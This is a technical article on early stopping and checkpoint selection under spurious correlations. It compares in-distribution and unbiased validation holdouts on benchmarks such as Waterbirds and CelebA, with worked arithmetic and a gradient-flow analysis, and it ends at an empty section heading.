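# Early Stopping under Spurious Correlations: In-Distribution versus Unbiased Validation Data

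## Early stopping, holdout data and spurious correlations

Early stopping is a common way of deciding how long to train a machine-learning model. The developer holds some labelled data out of training, scores the model on them at regular intervals, and keeps the version that scored best. The method relies on the held-out data resembling the data the model will be used on.

That assumption can fail unnoticed when the data contain a spurious correlation, a link between the correct label and some other property that holds in the collected data but not reliably elsewhere. If most photographs of gulls show the sea, a model can score well by recognising the sea. Data held out from the same collection contain the same link, so a high average score on them does not reveal the shortcut, and early stopping may keep a version of the model that fails on a gull in a car park. Validation data in which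 the background carries no information about the bird would give a different score, and can lead early stopping to keep a different version.

### Checkpoints, and two ways to choose one

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters in many small steps, each of which lowers the error on some training examples. One pass through the training set is an epoch. Developers commonly save the parameters after every epoch, and each saved state is a checkpoint. A run of 300 epochs therefore yields 300 models, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{300}$, which share the same architecture and training data but behave differently.

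The last model produced during training need not be the best. Error on the training data keeps falling, while error on new data levels off at some point and starts to rise again, as *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues, 2017) describes. Training error doesn't show when this happens, so developers keep some labelled data out of training and use it to choose a model. This is the holdout, which most papers call the validation set. A third portion of the data, the test set, serves only to measure the model finally chosen. Every example in the holdout is one fewer to train on, but a small holdout gives a noisy score, because the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of examples.

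A developer can use the holdout score in two ways, which Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compare experimentally. In after-the-fact selection, training runs for a fixed number of epochs $E$, and the developer then keeps the checkpoint with the best holdout score $v$:

$$e^\star = \arg\max_{1 \le e \le E} v(\theta_e).$$

A patience rule also uses the score to decide when to end the run. Training stops once the score has failed to improve for a set number of epochs, and the developer keeps the best checkpoint up to then. With a patience of five, a run whose score peaks at epoch 12 stops at epoch 17, and the developer keeps the checkpoint from epoch 12. If the score would have reached a new high at epoch 30, the patience rule misses that checkpoint, which the developer could have selected after a full run.

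In one set of experiments, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) uses "early stopping" to mean training for a small number of epochs fixed in advance, without using a holdout score to decide when to stop.

### A spurious correlation in bird pictures

Waterbirds is the standard image task for studying the problem. Sagawa and colleagues built it by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird (a seabird or waterfowl) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of landbirds appear in front of a forest.

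In Waterbirds, the image background is the spurious attribute, a property that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably where the model will be used. The bird's appearance is the core feature, which predicts the label everywhere. All examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute form a group, so Waterbirds has four groups. The training set's majority groups, where the correlation holds, contain 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Its minority groups, where the correlation does not hold, contain 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A group label is an annotation of which group an example belongs to, and it requires someone to record the background as well as the species.

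Write $A_g$ for a model's accuracy on group $g$, and $q_g$ for that group's share of the holdout. Three summaries of the same model are then in common use:

- Average accuracy, $\sum_g q_g A_g$, is the share of all holdout examples that the model classifies correctly. Large groups dominate it.
- Group-balanced accuracy, $\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_g A_g$, where $|G|$ is the number of groups, counts every group equally.
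- Worst-group accuracy, $\min_g A_g$, is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

Average, group-balanced and worst-group accuracy can differ widely. A classifier that used only the background would get every majority example right and every minority example wrong. On data with the same group proportions as the training set, its average accuracy would be 95.0%, its group-balanced accuracy 50% and its worst-group accuracy 0%.

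Real models are less extreme. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports test accuracies for a model trained by ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss over the training set. The model correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land, 96.3% of waterbirds on water, 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. Weighted by the training counts, these average 97.3%. The group-balanced average is 85.4% and the worst-group accuracy is 72.6%. The model has learned a good deal about birds, since it gets most of the minority examples right, but it still relies on the background enough that its accuracy drops by more than 20 points when the background doesn't match the bird.

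### In-distribution and unbiased holdouts

Let $p(y,a)$ be the share of the training data with label $y$ and spurious attribute $a$, and $q(y,a)$ the same share in the holdout.

An **in-distribution holdout** is a random draw from the same source as the training data. Apart from sampling noise, $q(y,a) = p(y,a)$, so the holdout has the same correlations as the training set.

In an **unbiased holdout**, the spurious attribute is independent of the label, so $q(y,a) = q(y)\,q(a)$. In the bird task, the proportion of waterbirds is then the same over water as over land. The groups can differ in size. For example, a holdout with far more landbirds than waterbirds is still unbiased if both kinds of bird are split between the backgrounds in the same ratio. The average accuracy on an unbiased holdout equals the group-balanced accuracy only when all groups are equally large.

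Validation data in which the label $y$ and the attribute $a$ are independent can be collected or constructed that way, or obtained by weighting each example in a group-labelled in-distribution holdout by $p(y)\,p(a)/p(y,a)$. With the Waterbirds training proportions, each waterbird on land would then count about 15 times and each landbird on land about 0.8 times. Giving every group the same total weight also works and yields group-balanced accuracy directly, but neither weighting adds examples from the rare groups.

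Comparisons between the two kinds of holdout usually assume that only the group frequencies differ, so a waterbird on land looks the same in either set. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic data that fit this assumption. The attribute agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 50% of the time in the test data, and nothing else about the examples changes. Under that assumption, the make-up of the holdout affects only the weights $q_g$ in the average, not any $A_g$.

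Here, "unbiased" data means data with no link between attribute and label. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) uses the word the same way, defining "unbiased accuracy" as accuracy on a test set with no such link. Statisticians use it differently, calling an estimator unbiased if it is right on average over repeated samples. Mahsereci and colleagues point out that the loss on any set of independent draws from a population is an unbiased estimator of the loss on that population. In this statistical sense, an in-distribution holdout gives an unbiased estimate of performance on data like the training data, spurious correlation included. A holdout without the link between attribute and label will generally misestimate that performance.

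Finally, an **out-of-distribution holdout** comes from a different source than the training data, such as another hospital or year. It need not be balanced or match the test data, and it may contain its own spurious correlation.

### The four standard datasets

Most experiments on this subject use Waterbirds and three other datasets.

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to tell whether the person has blond hair. The spurious attribute is gender. In the training set, 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men.

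MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The attribute is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence. Crowd workers often wrote contradictions by negating something, so 76% of training pairs with one of these words are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest.

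CivilComments consists of online comments, which the model must classify as toxic or not. The attribute is whether the comment mentions any of eight demographic identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. The link between attribute and label is weaker here. About 16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of those that do not.

The counts below come from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) gives the same counts. The percentages are shares of the whole training set or holdout.

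| Dataset | Group | Training | Official holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird, land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 467 (38.9%) |
| | landbird, water | 184 (3.8%) | 466 (38.9%) |
| | waterbird, land | 56 (1.2%) | 133 (11.1%) |
| | waterbird, water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 133 (11.1%) |
| CelebA | not blond, female | 71,629 (44.0%) | 8,535 (43.0%) |
| | not blond, male | 66,874 (41.1%) | 8,276 (41.7%) |
| | blond, female | 22,880 (14.1%) | 2,874 (14.5%) |
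| | blond, male | 1,387 (0.9%) | 182 (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 (27.9%) | 22,814 (27.7%) |
| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 (5.4%) | 4,634 (5.6%) |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 (32.7%) | 26,949 (32.7%) |
| | entailment, negation | 1,521 (0.7%) | 613 (0.7%) |
| | neither, no negation | 66,630 (32.3%) | 26,655 (32.3%) |
| | neither, negation | 1,992 (1.0%) | 797 (1.0%) |
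| CivilComments | not toxic, no identity | 148,186 (55.1%) | 25,159 (55.7%) |
| | not toxic, identity | 90,337 (33.6%) | 14,966 (33.1%) |
| | toxic, no identity | 12,731 (4.7%) | 2,111 (4.7%) |
| | toxic, identity | 17,784 (6.6%) | 2,944 (6.5%) |

Some papers attach different group names to the counts in the Waterbirds row. A table in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the 56 images as land birds on water and the 3,498 as water birds on water, which appears to swap both the bird names and the background names. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, describe the smallest group as waterbirds on land, and the counts in *ExMap* (2024) agree with them. The running text of *Mind the GAP* (2024) has a similar slip. These errors reverse which kind of bird is rare, but they do not affect worst-group accuracy, which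 is the lowest accuracy of any group, whatever the groups are called.

The term "minority" can also mislead. In CelebA, non-blond women count as a minority group because they go against the correlation, although they are the largest group in the dataset. Models fail on blond men instead. The ordinary model of Liu and colleagues classified 95.1% of non-blond women correctly, but 47.2% of blond men. Liu and colleagues also find it unclear how to separate majority from minority groups in MultiNLI, which has three labels.

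CivilComments has two versions, and their worst-group accuracies are not comparable. The table shows the coarse version, which has a single yes-or-no attribute. The other version treats the eight identities separately and crosses each with the label, which gives 16 groups. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. The smallest training group in this version has 1,045 examples, according to *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022).

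### What the official holdouts contain

Three of the four official holdouts are, for practical purposes, in-distribution. For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues pooled the available data and split them at random. CelebA comes with a ready-made split, and the group shares in its holdout differ from the training shares by at most about one percentage point.

Waterbirds is the exception because its holdout is unbiased. Its creators took a random 20% of the original bird training photographs for the holdout, then placed half of each kind of bird on each background. The groups are still not balanced, since landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about 3.5 to 1. The test set follows the same pattern. The appendix to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* explains that the dataset is small and that, without rebalancing, the rare groups would have had too few images to measure their accuracy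 reliably. An in-distribution holdout of the same size would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single image would move that group's accuracy by seven points. The paper also stresses that a holdout in a typical application would not look like this one, and that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy on a skewed holdout would probably be harder and noisier.

"Average accuracy on the holdout" therefore means different things on different datasets. The group accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured on the test sets show by how much, if one assumes that the model would do equally well on each group in the holdout:

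| Score of the ordinary model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Average, groups weighted as in training | 97.3% | 95.6% |
| Average, groups weighted as in the official holdout | 85.9% | 95.5% |
| Group-balanced accuracy | 85.4% | 82.7% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 72.6% | 47.2% |

The choice between the first two rows hardly matters on CelebA, but it makes a difference of more than 11 points on Waterbirds. Many papers address this by computing accuracy on each Waterbirds test group and then averaging the results, weighting each group by its share of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues do so, and *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) follows them. This corrects the reported average, but not the holdout score used to pick the checkpoint, unless the developer reweights that as well. A developer who picks a Waterbirds checkpoint by plain average accuracy on the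 official holdout has used an unbiased holdout, even without looking at any group labels.

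## How the make-up of a holdout decides which checkpoint is kept

A checkpoint's average accuracy on a holdout is $S = \sum_g q_g A_g$, where $q_g$ is group $g$'s share of the holdout and $A_g$ is the checkpoint's accuracy on that group. If two holdouts differ only in their group shares, any difference in which checkpoint has the best average accuracy comes from those shares, apart from sampling noise.

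### The exchange rate between groups

Merge the majority groups into one and the minority groups into another, and let $q$ be the majority's share of the holdout. Between an earlier and a later checkpoint, majority accuracy falls by $L$ points and minority accuracy rises by $G$ points. The score changes by

$$\Delta S = (1-q)\,G - q\,L,$$

so the later checkpoint scores higher only if

$$\frac{G}{L} > \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

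The right-hand side is the number of points the minority must gain to offset each point the majority loses. It is 19 when the majority share is 95%, as in the Waterbirds training set, 9 when the share is 90%, and 1 when the holdout is balanced. On a holdout with a 95% majority, a checkpoint that gains one point on the majority therefore scores higher even if it loses 18 points on the minority.

With more than two groups, the rate at which a gain on one group offsets a loss on another is the ratio of their sizes. In the Waterbirds training proportions, a one-point loss on landbirds on land backgrounds cancels a 62-point gain on waterbirds on land backgrounds. In the official Waterbirds holdout, the same loss cancels a gain of only 3.5 points. The imbalance is greater in CelebA's official holdout, where blond men make up 0.9% of the examples. If accuracy fell by one point on everyone else,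 an improvement from 0% to 100% on blond men would not offset the loss.

Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training on CelebA with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. With the same strong penalty on large weights, the ordinary model reached 95.8% average and 37.8% worst-group test accuracy, while the group DRO model reached 93.5% and 86.7%. A developer who chose by average accuracy on similar data would keep the ordinary model, gaining 2.3 points in average accuracy but losing about 49 on the worst group.

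The make-up of the holdout also affects what looks like progress early in a run. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, analyse a two-class model that has so far learned only the spurious attribute. Its predictions match the attribute except in a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases, so it is right on $1-\epsilon$ of the majority and on $\epsilon$ of the minority. With a 95% majority, its in-distribution score is

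$$0.95(1-\epsilon) + 0.05\,\epsilon = 0.95 - 0.9\,\epsilon.$$

If the network gets better at recognising backgrounds and $\epsilon$ falls from 20% to 2%, this score rises from 77% to 93.2%. The balanced score, $\tfrac12(1-\epsilon) + \tfrac12\epsilon$, stays at 50% over the same stretch of training because it does not depend on $\epsilon$.

### An invented run with three checkpoints

The hypothetical numbers below illustrate how the exchange rate applies over a training run. The majority is 95% of the in-distribution holdout and half of the balanced one.

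| Checkpoint | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | In-distribution score | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 3 | 99 | 40 | 96.05 | 69.5 |
| Epoch 10 | 97 | 70 | 95.65 | 83.5 |
| Epoch 30 | 99.5 | 55 | 97.28 | 77.25 |

Between epochs 3 and 10, the majority loses 2 points and the minority gains 30, or 15 points gained for each point lost. The in-distribution score falls because it needs a gain of 19 for each point lost to break even, while the balanced score rises by 14 points. Between epochs 10 and 30, the majority gains 2.5 points and the minority loses 15. The in-distribution score rises, and would have risen even if the minority had lost 47 points.

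After-the-fact selection on the in-distribution holdout therefore keeps epoch 30. On the balanced holdout it keeps epoch 10.

A patience rule can select a third checkpoint. Suppose the holdout's bias keeps the in-distribution score below 96.05 from epoch 4 to epoch 10, and the score recovers only later. With a patience of five, training stops at epoch 8 and the developer keeps the checkpoint from epoch 3. Epoch 30 is better than epoch 3 on both groups, so no choice of group shares could justify keeping epoch 3.

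In this example, a holdout can select the better checkpoint without being exactly balanced. Epoch 10 beats epoch 30 whenever the exchange rate is below 6, which means a majority share below about 86%. A holdout with 80% majority examples would still carry a strong spurious correlation, yet it would select the same checkpoint as a balanced one. How much correction is enough depends on how checkpoints in a particular run trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on the other, which a developer can't know without measuring accuracy by group.

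Real runs can show the same dip. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2024) plots validation accuracy over a full training run of a ResNet-34, a mid-sized image network, on Waterbirds. For a number of epochs, accuracy kept rising on images where bird and background disagree and fell on images where they agree. Average accuracy also fell, then recovered. The paper attributes this to the network unlearning a shortcut it had learned first, and notes that early stopping would end the run during this period.

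### Why a larger in-distribution holdout does not help

A larger holdout from the same source gives a more precise score but doesn't change the group proportions. The added precision is enough to select the best checkpoint for balanced data only if that checkpoint also has the highest in-distribution accuracy.

In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, so a model that recognised every bird would score 100% on any holdout, whether in-distribution or unbiased. The two kinds of holdout can therefore differ only in how they rank imperfect models. When the core feature is noisy, meaning that even a perfect reading of it sometimes gives the wrong label, the best possible model is no longer the same for both.

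Take a task with two equally common labels. The spurious attribute points to the correct label 95% of the time and the core feature 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two agree, there is nothing to decide. They disagree in 18.5% of cases:

- The attribute is right and the core feature wrong in $0.95 \times 0.15 = 14.25\%$ of cases.
- The core feature is right and the attribute wrong in $0.05 \times 0.85 = 4.25\%$ of cases.

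When the spurious attribute and the core feature conflict in in-distribution data, the attribute is right more than three times as often. The best possible classifier on in-distribution data therefore always follows the attribute and is right 95% of the time. On balanced data, where the attribute carries no information about the label, the same classifier is right 50% of the time. A classifier that follows the core feature scores 85% on both. The core-feature classifier might occasionally score higher on a small in-distribution holdout by chance, but a larger holdout makes this less likely and so increases the chance of selecting the wrong classifier.

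Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, derive a similar result for linear models that predict a number instead of a class. They assume unlimited training data. The predictor with the lowest in-distribution error then gives the core feature the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

and the spurious feature the weight $1-\alpha$, where $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ are the noise variances of the two features. If the core feature has no noise, $\alpha$ is 1 and the best predictor ignores the spurious feature. If the core feature's noise variance is three times that of the spurious feature, $\alpha$ is 0.25. The number of examples appears nowhere in the formula.

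The same authors added noise to Waterbirds by flipping labels, then measured whether ordinary training had improved a pretrained network's internal features. To do this, they refitted only the last layer on data in which background and label are unrelated. Ordinary training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points without flipped labels, but lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% of labels were flipped. The experiment did not test checkpoint selection, but it suggests that the standard Waterbirds task, with its noise-free labels, is a mild case.

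Colored MNIST is the best-known dataset with a noisy core feature. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) built it from images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Each image was also coloured red or green. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. An ordinary model reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, while a model that saw only greyscale images got 73.5% and 73.0%. The colour-reading model therefore looks about 14 points better when judged by training-environment accuracy. The test is harsher than a balanced one because it reverses the correlation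 instead of just removing it. A model that relied purely on colour would score 10% on this test and 50% on balanced data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much the choice of validation data matters on this task. They hid each environment in turn as the test set, trained models with 20 random hyperparameter settings per method, and chose among them using different validation sets. When the validation data came from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 52.0% accuracy on the hidden environment, and Arjovsky and colleagues' own method, which looks for features whose link to the label is the same in every environment, averaged 51.8%. When the validation data came from the hidden environment, the averages were 58.5% and 70.2%. The search over settings was the same in both cases, so a developer with in-distribution validation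 data would have seen almost none of the newer method's advantage.

The effect was much smaller on the other six datasets in the study. For ordinary training, average accuracy over all seven datasets rose only from 67.0% to 68.9%, and accuracy on Office-Home fell slightly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the environments in those six datasets differ in how images look, such as photographs versus drawings, but probably not in how an image relates to its label. A holdout from a different source matters most when the link between attribute and label changes.

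In the appendix to *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), models with higher validation accuracy on Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset, tended to have lower accuracy out of distribution. Teney, Oh and Lin (2022) found similar inverse relations in several real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They argue that earlier studies could miss the pattern because of which models they compared. Selecting models by in-distribution accuracy discards the ones that would reveal the trade-off.

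### Data, score and rule are separate choices

The phrase "early stopping on the validation set" doesn't specify which data the developer used, which score they computed, or which rule they applied to the scores to choose a checkpoint. Papers often describe these three things together, which makes results hard to compare.

Validation data can be in-distribution, unbiased or out-of-distribution. A developer who has group labels can partly make up for not having unbiased data by reweighting an in-distribution holdout to get a balanced score. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, study a case where some combinations of label and attribute are missing from both the training and the validation data. Reweighting fails there because it cannot recover the accuracy on a group that has no examples.

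Group-balanced and worst-group accuracy can also rank checkpoints differently. For example, a checkpoint with 99% majority and 70% minority accuracy has a higher group-balanced accuracy than one with 80% and 75% (84.5% against 77.5%), but a lower worst-group accuracy (70% against 75%). Worst-group accuracy has no exchange rate in the sense used above, because a gain on the weakest group counts in full as long as no other group drops below it.

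Accuracy counts each mistake once, whereas cross-entropy, the usual training loss, grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the average loss is 0.02 on the majority and 2.0 on the minority. With a 95% majority, the overall loss is $0.019 + 0.100$, so 84% of it comes from the minority, which is only 5% of the examples. In-distribution loss can thus be far more sensitive to the minority than in-distribution accuracy is. It still isn't a reliable substitute for a balanced score, because it also depends on the model's confidence, and a checkpoint can have a worse loss than another without making more mistakes.

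*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compares three ways of selecting models that must handle combinations of attributes missing from the training data: by in-distribution accuracy, by accuracy on one held-out combination, and by a weighted mixture of the two. The mixture gives the held-out combination only a small weight, because models that did well on new combinations often fitted the familiar ones poorly.

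The selection rule varies as much as the data and the score. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected on data from the test environment, they disallowed early stopping to limit how often they evaluated a method on that environment. Every run lasted the same number of steps, and they considered only its final checkpoint. *WOODS* (2022), a set of benchmarks for time series, adds a two-stage procedure. The developer keeps the checkpoint from each run that does best on in-distribution validation data, then uses test-environment data to choose between runs. Both procedures count as selection on test-environment data, but neither uses those data to choose a checkpoint within a run. If the developer has discarded the good checkpoints in every run because of in-distribution results, a better holdout at the second stage cannot recover them.

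### Score and rule without a spurious correlation

The score and the rule also affect each other when the holdout is a fair sample. Apicella and colleagues tested this with small one-hidden-layer networks on 26 tabular datasets and with the much deeper ResNet-50 on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet-200. They trained with cross-entropy, its variant PolyLoss, and C-Loss, which limits the influence of badly misclassified examples. They judged the chosen checkpoints by accuracy, macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes with equal weight), and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which accounts for every type of error.

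Each network trained for its full number of epochs, up to 20,000 on the tabular data. The recorded scores then showed where a patience of 20 would have stopped the run, so both rules were applied to the same checkpoints. Each chosen checkpoint was compared with the best one in its run by the relative gap in test accuracy. If the best checkpoint had an accuracy of 80% and the chosen one had 72%, the gap is 10%. To capture bad outcomes, the results include the 95th percentile of these gaps, which only the worst 5% of cases exceed.

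The results for tabular data and cross-entropy training show how the two choices interact:

| Target measure | Checkpoint chosen by | Gap, after-the-fact selection | Gap, patience of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | cross-entropy loss | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Accuracy | accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| Macro-F1 | cross-entropy loss | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Macro-F1 | macro-F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |
| MCC | cross-entropy loss | 16.5% | 18.5% |
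| MCC | MCC | 10.7% | 32.4% |

For each measure, scoring checkpoints by the measure itself works better than scoring them by loss when the whole run is available, but worse under the patience rule. A likely reason is that accuracy and similar measures change only when a prediction flips. They can stay the same for 20 epochs while the loss keeps falling, and the patience rule counts a tie as no improvement.

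The ranking did not hold for images. After cross-entropy training, choosing the checkpoint by cross-entropy loss gave an accuracy gap of 18.3% under both stopping rules, compared with 1.6% when choosing by C-Loss. The largest reversal came from image models trained with C-Loss, where choosing by macro-F1 gave a macro-F1 gap of 3.7% after a full run and 97.2% with patience, so in the worst cases patience ended training before the model had learned much. No score was best in every case, and Apicella and colleagues advise choosing the score and stopping rule together.

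The study did not introduce a spurious correlation, and its holdouts and test sets come from the same source as the training data, so its gaps measure only the effect of score and rule. Macro-F1 is also not a substitute for a group-balanced score, because it balances labels and not attributes. If a developer reweighted an in-distribution Waterbirds holdout so that both kinds of bird counted equally, 95% of each kind would still appear on its usual background, and the exchange rate would still be 19.

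Stopping too early also remains a risk on an unbiased holdout. In Garg and colleagues' simplified model, balanced accuracy stays at 50% while the network is only getting better at recognising backgrounds, so a short patience rule could end the run before the network has learned anything about birds. A developer who can complete the full run avoids this by saving every checkpoint and choosing afterwards.

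## How a network's reliance on a spurious feature changes during training

A network's reliance on a spurious feature, such as an image's background, changes during training and can increase or decrease. If it stayed constant after the first epoch, every checkpoint would fail on the minority groups in the same way, and no validation set could help choose a better one. The simplest example of this change has only two features, and its training can be worked out exactly.

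### A dataset with four points

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why ordinary training uses spurious features even when the core feature alone would be enough. In their smallest example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each input has a core feature that always equals $y$ and a spurious feature that equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The four possible inputs correspond to the four Waterbirds groups.

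The model is a linear classifier with weights $w_{\text{core}}$ and $w_{\text{spu}}$, both starting at zero. Its margin on an example is the weighted sum of the features multiplied by $y$, which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. The margin is $w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}}$ on the majority and $w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{spu}}$ on the minority. Training minimises the exponential loss, a close relative of cross-entropy:

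$$L = p\,e^{-(w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}})} + (1-p)\,e^{-(w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{spu}})}.$$

Nagarajan and colleagues analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that training time $t$ is continuous. (At a learning rate of 0.01, $t = 1$ corresponds to about 100 ordinary steps.) The majority margin then grows at the rate $2p$ times its own exponential loss, and the minority margin at $2(1-p)$ times its own. Solving the two equations gives

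$$m_{\text{maj}} = \ln(1+2pt), \qquad m_{\text{min}} = \ln(1+2(1-p)t).$$

Half the sum of the margins is the core weight, and half the difference is the spurious weight. For $p = 0.9$ they develop as follows:

| Time $t$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Ratio of spurious to core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |

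The spurious weight rises towards a ceiling of $\tfrac12 \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, about 1.10 here, and never shrinks. The model's relative reliance on the spurious feature falls only because the core weight keeps growing. That growth is very slow, so halving the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight from 0.26 to 0.13 takes a hundred times as much training.

The network comes to rely on the spurious feature at the very start of training. While all weights are near zero, every example has the same loss and affects the weights equally strongly. Majority examples, a fraction $p$ of the data, increase the spurious weight, and minority examples, the remaining $1-p$, decrease it. Its net update is therefore proportional to $2p-1$, or 0.8 when $p = 0.9$, compared with 1 for the core weight. Later, as the model fits the data, the loss and its gradients shrink, so they do little to change the balance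 between the two weights.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a more general version for linear classifiers with many core features. If the core features have the same distribution in the majority and the minority, the ratio of the spurious part of the output to the core part shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, times a factor that increases with $p$. For the four-point dataset, the formulas give a ratio at $t = 100$ of 0.04 for $p = 0.6$, 0.26 for $p = 0.9$ and 0.66 for $p = 0.99$.

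Both margins are positive as soon as training starts, so this model classifies all four points correctly at every checkpoint. Its reliance on the spurious feature causes errors only if that feature becomes larger after training. At $t = 10$, increasing the feature to 2.2 times its training size would be enough to reverse the model's predictions on the minority, compared with 7.9 times at $t = 10{,}000$.

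Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in neural networks. They started with a training set whose majority and minority groups were the same size, then copied the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copying adds no new images, so it changed only how often each group appeared. For both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, networks trained on the enlarged set performed worse than those trained on the original when the spurious feature changed at test time.

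### A cause that longer training does not remove

The same paper identifies a second cause, which it calls a geometric skew. If frequencies were the only problem, training for longer would always help, however slowly.

With losses of this kind and data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent gradually approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every training example a margin of at least 1. This classifier does not use the spurious feature on the four-point dataset, but it often does on richer data, because fitting more examples takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this growth in weights on digits and on CIFAR-10, and conjectured that it occurs because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples.

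A classifier that uses only core features needs weights large enough to fit the whole training set. A classifier can instead use the spurious feature to fit the majority examples, and use core features only as much as needed to correct the minority examples. When the minority is small, the second classifier needs smaller weights, so it is the max-margin solution.

Let $r$ be the size of the core weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for the whole set. In its simplified form, for a spurious feature of size 1, the theorem states that

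$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{spu}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If the minority needs only a sixteenth of the weight, the spurious weight is at least 0.5. Reversing the spurious feature then reduces the margin by at least 1, enough to bring an example with a margin of 1 to the decision boundary. As $r$ approaches 1, the upper bound falls to zero and the problem disappears. Longer training does not change $r$, which depends on the data. It only brings the model closer to the max-margin classifier and to that classifier's reliance on the spurious feature.

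### A spurious feature of size 2

In the four-point dataset with equal feature sizes, accuracy never shows the reliance on the spurious feature. It does if the spurious feature is twice as large, taking the values $+2$ and $-2$. The calculation below is not in Nagarajan and colleagues' paper, but it uses their loss function and the same gradient flow. For $p = 0.9$, the margins now influence each other:

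$$\frac{dm_{\text{maj}}}{dt} = 4.5\,e^{-m_{\text{maj}}} - 0.3\,e^{-m_{\text{min}}}, \qquad \frac{dm_{\text{min}}}{dt} = 0.5\,e^{-m_{\text{min}}} - 2.7\,e^{-m_{\text{maj}}}.$$

At the start, both exponentials equal 1, so the majority margin rises at a rate of 4.2 while the minority margin falls at a rate of 2.2. The minority margin reaches its lowest point, about $-0.43$, near $t = 0.7$. By then the model fits the majority so well that the majority contributes little to the gradient, and the minority margin starts to rise, crossing zero near $t = 3.1$.

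Until then the model gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong, so in-distribution accuracy stays at 90% and balanced accuracy at 50%. Both jump to 100% when the minority margin turns positive. With either holdout, a developer who checks accuracy every 0.25 units of time with a patience of five would stop at $t = 1.5$, halfway through the plateau, because neither accuracy has changed.

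Changing the score would help more here than changing the holdout. The average exponential loss falls throughout the plateau on the in-distribution holdout. On the balanced holdout, it never rises, and it drops from 1 to 0.56 by the time the minority margin crosses zero. The balanced loss barely falls for a short period early on, though, so a rule that requires a minimum improvement at each check might still stop training too soon.

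For a spurious feature of size $B$ and a core feature of size 1, the minority margin falls at first whenever

$$B^2(2p-1) > 1.$$

The initial harm depends on the spurious feature's size as well as on $p$, how often the feature agrees with the label. The harm never occurs when the two features are the same size, however strong the correlation, but it occurs for any $p$ above 62.5% when the spurious feature has size 2.

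### Neural networks and the simpler feature

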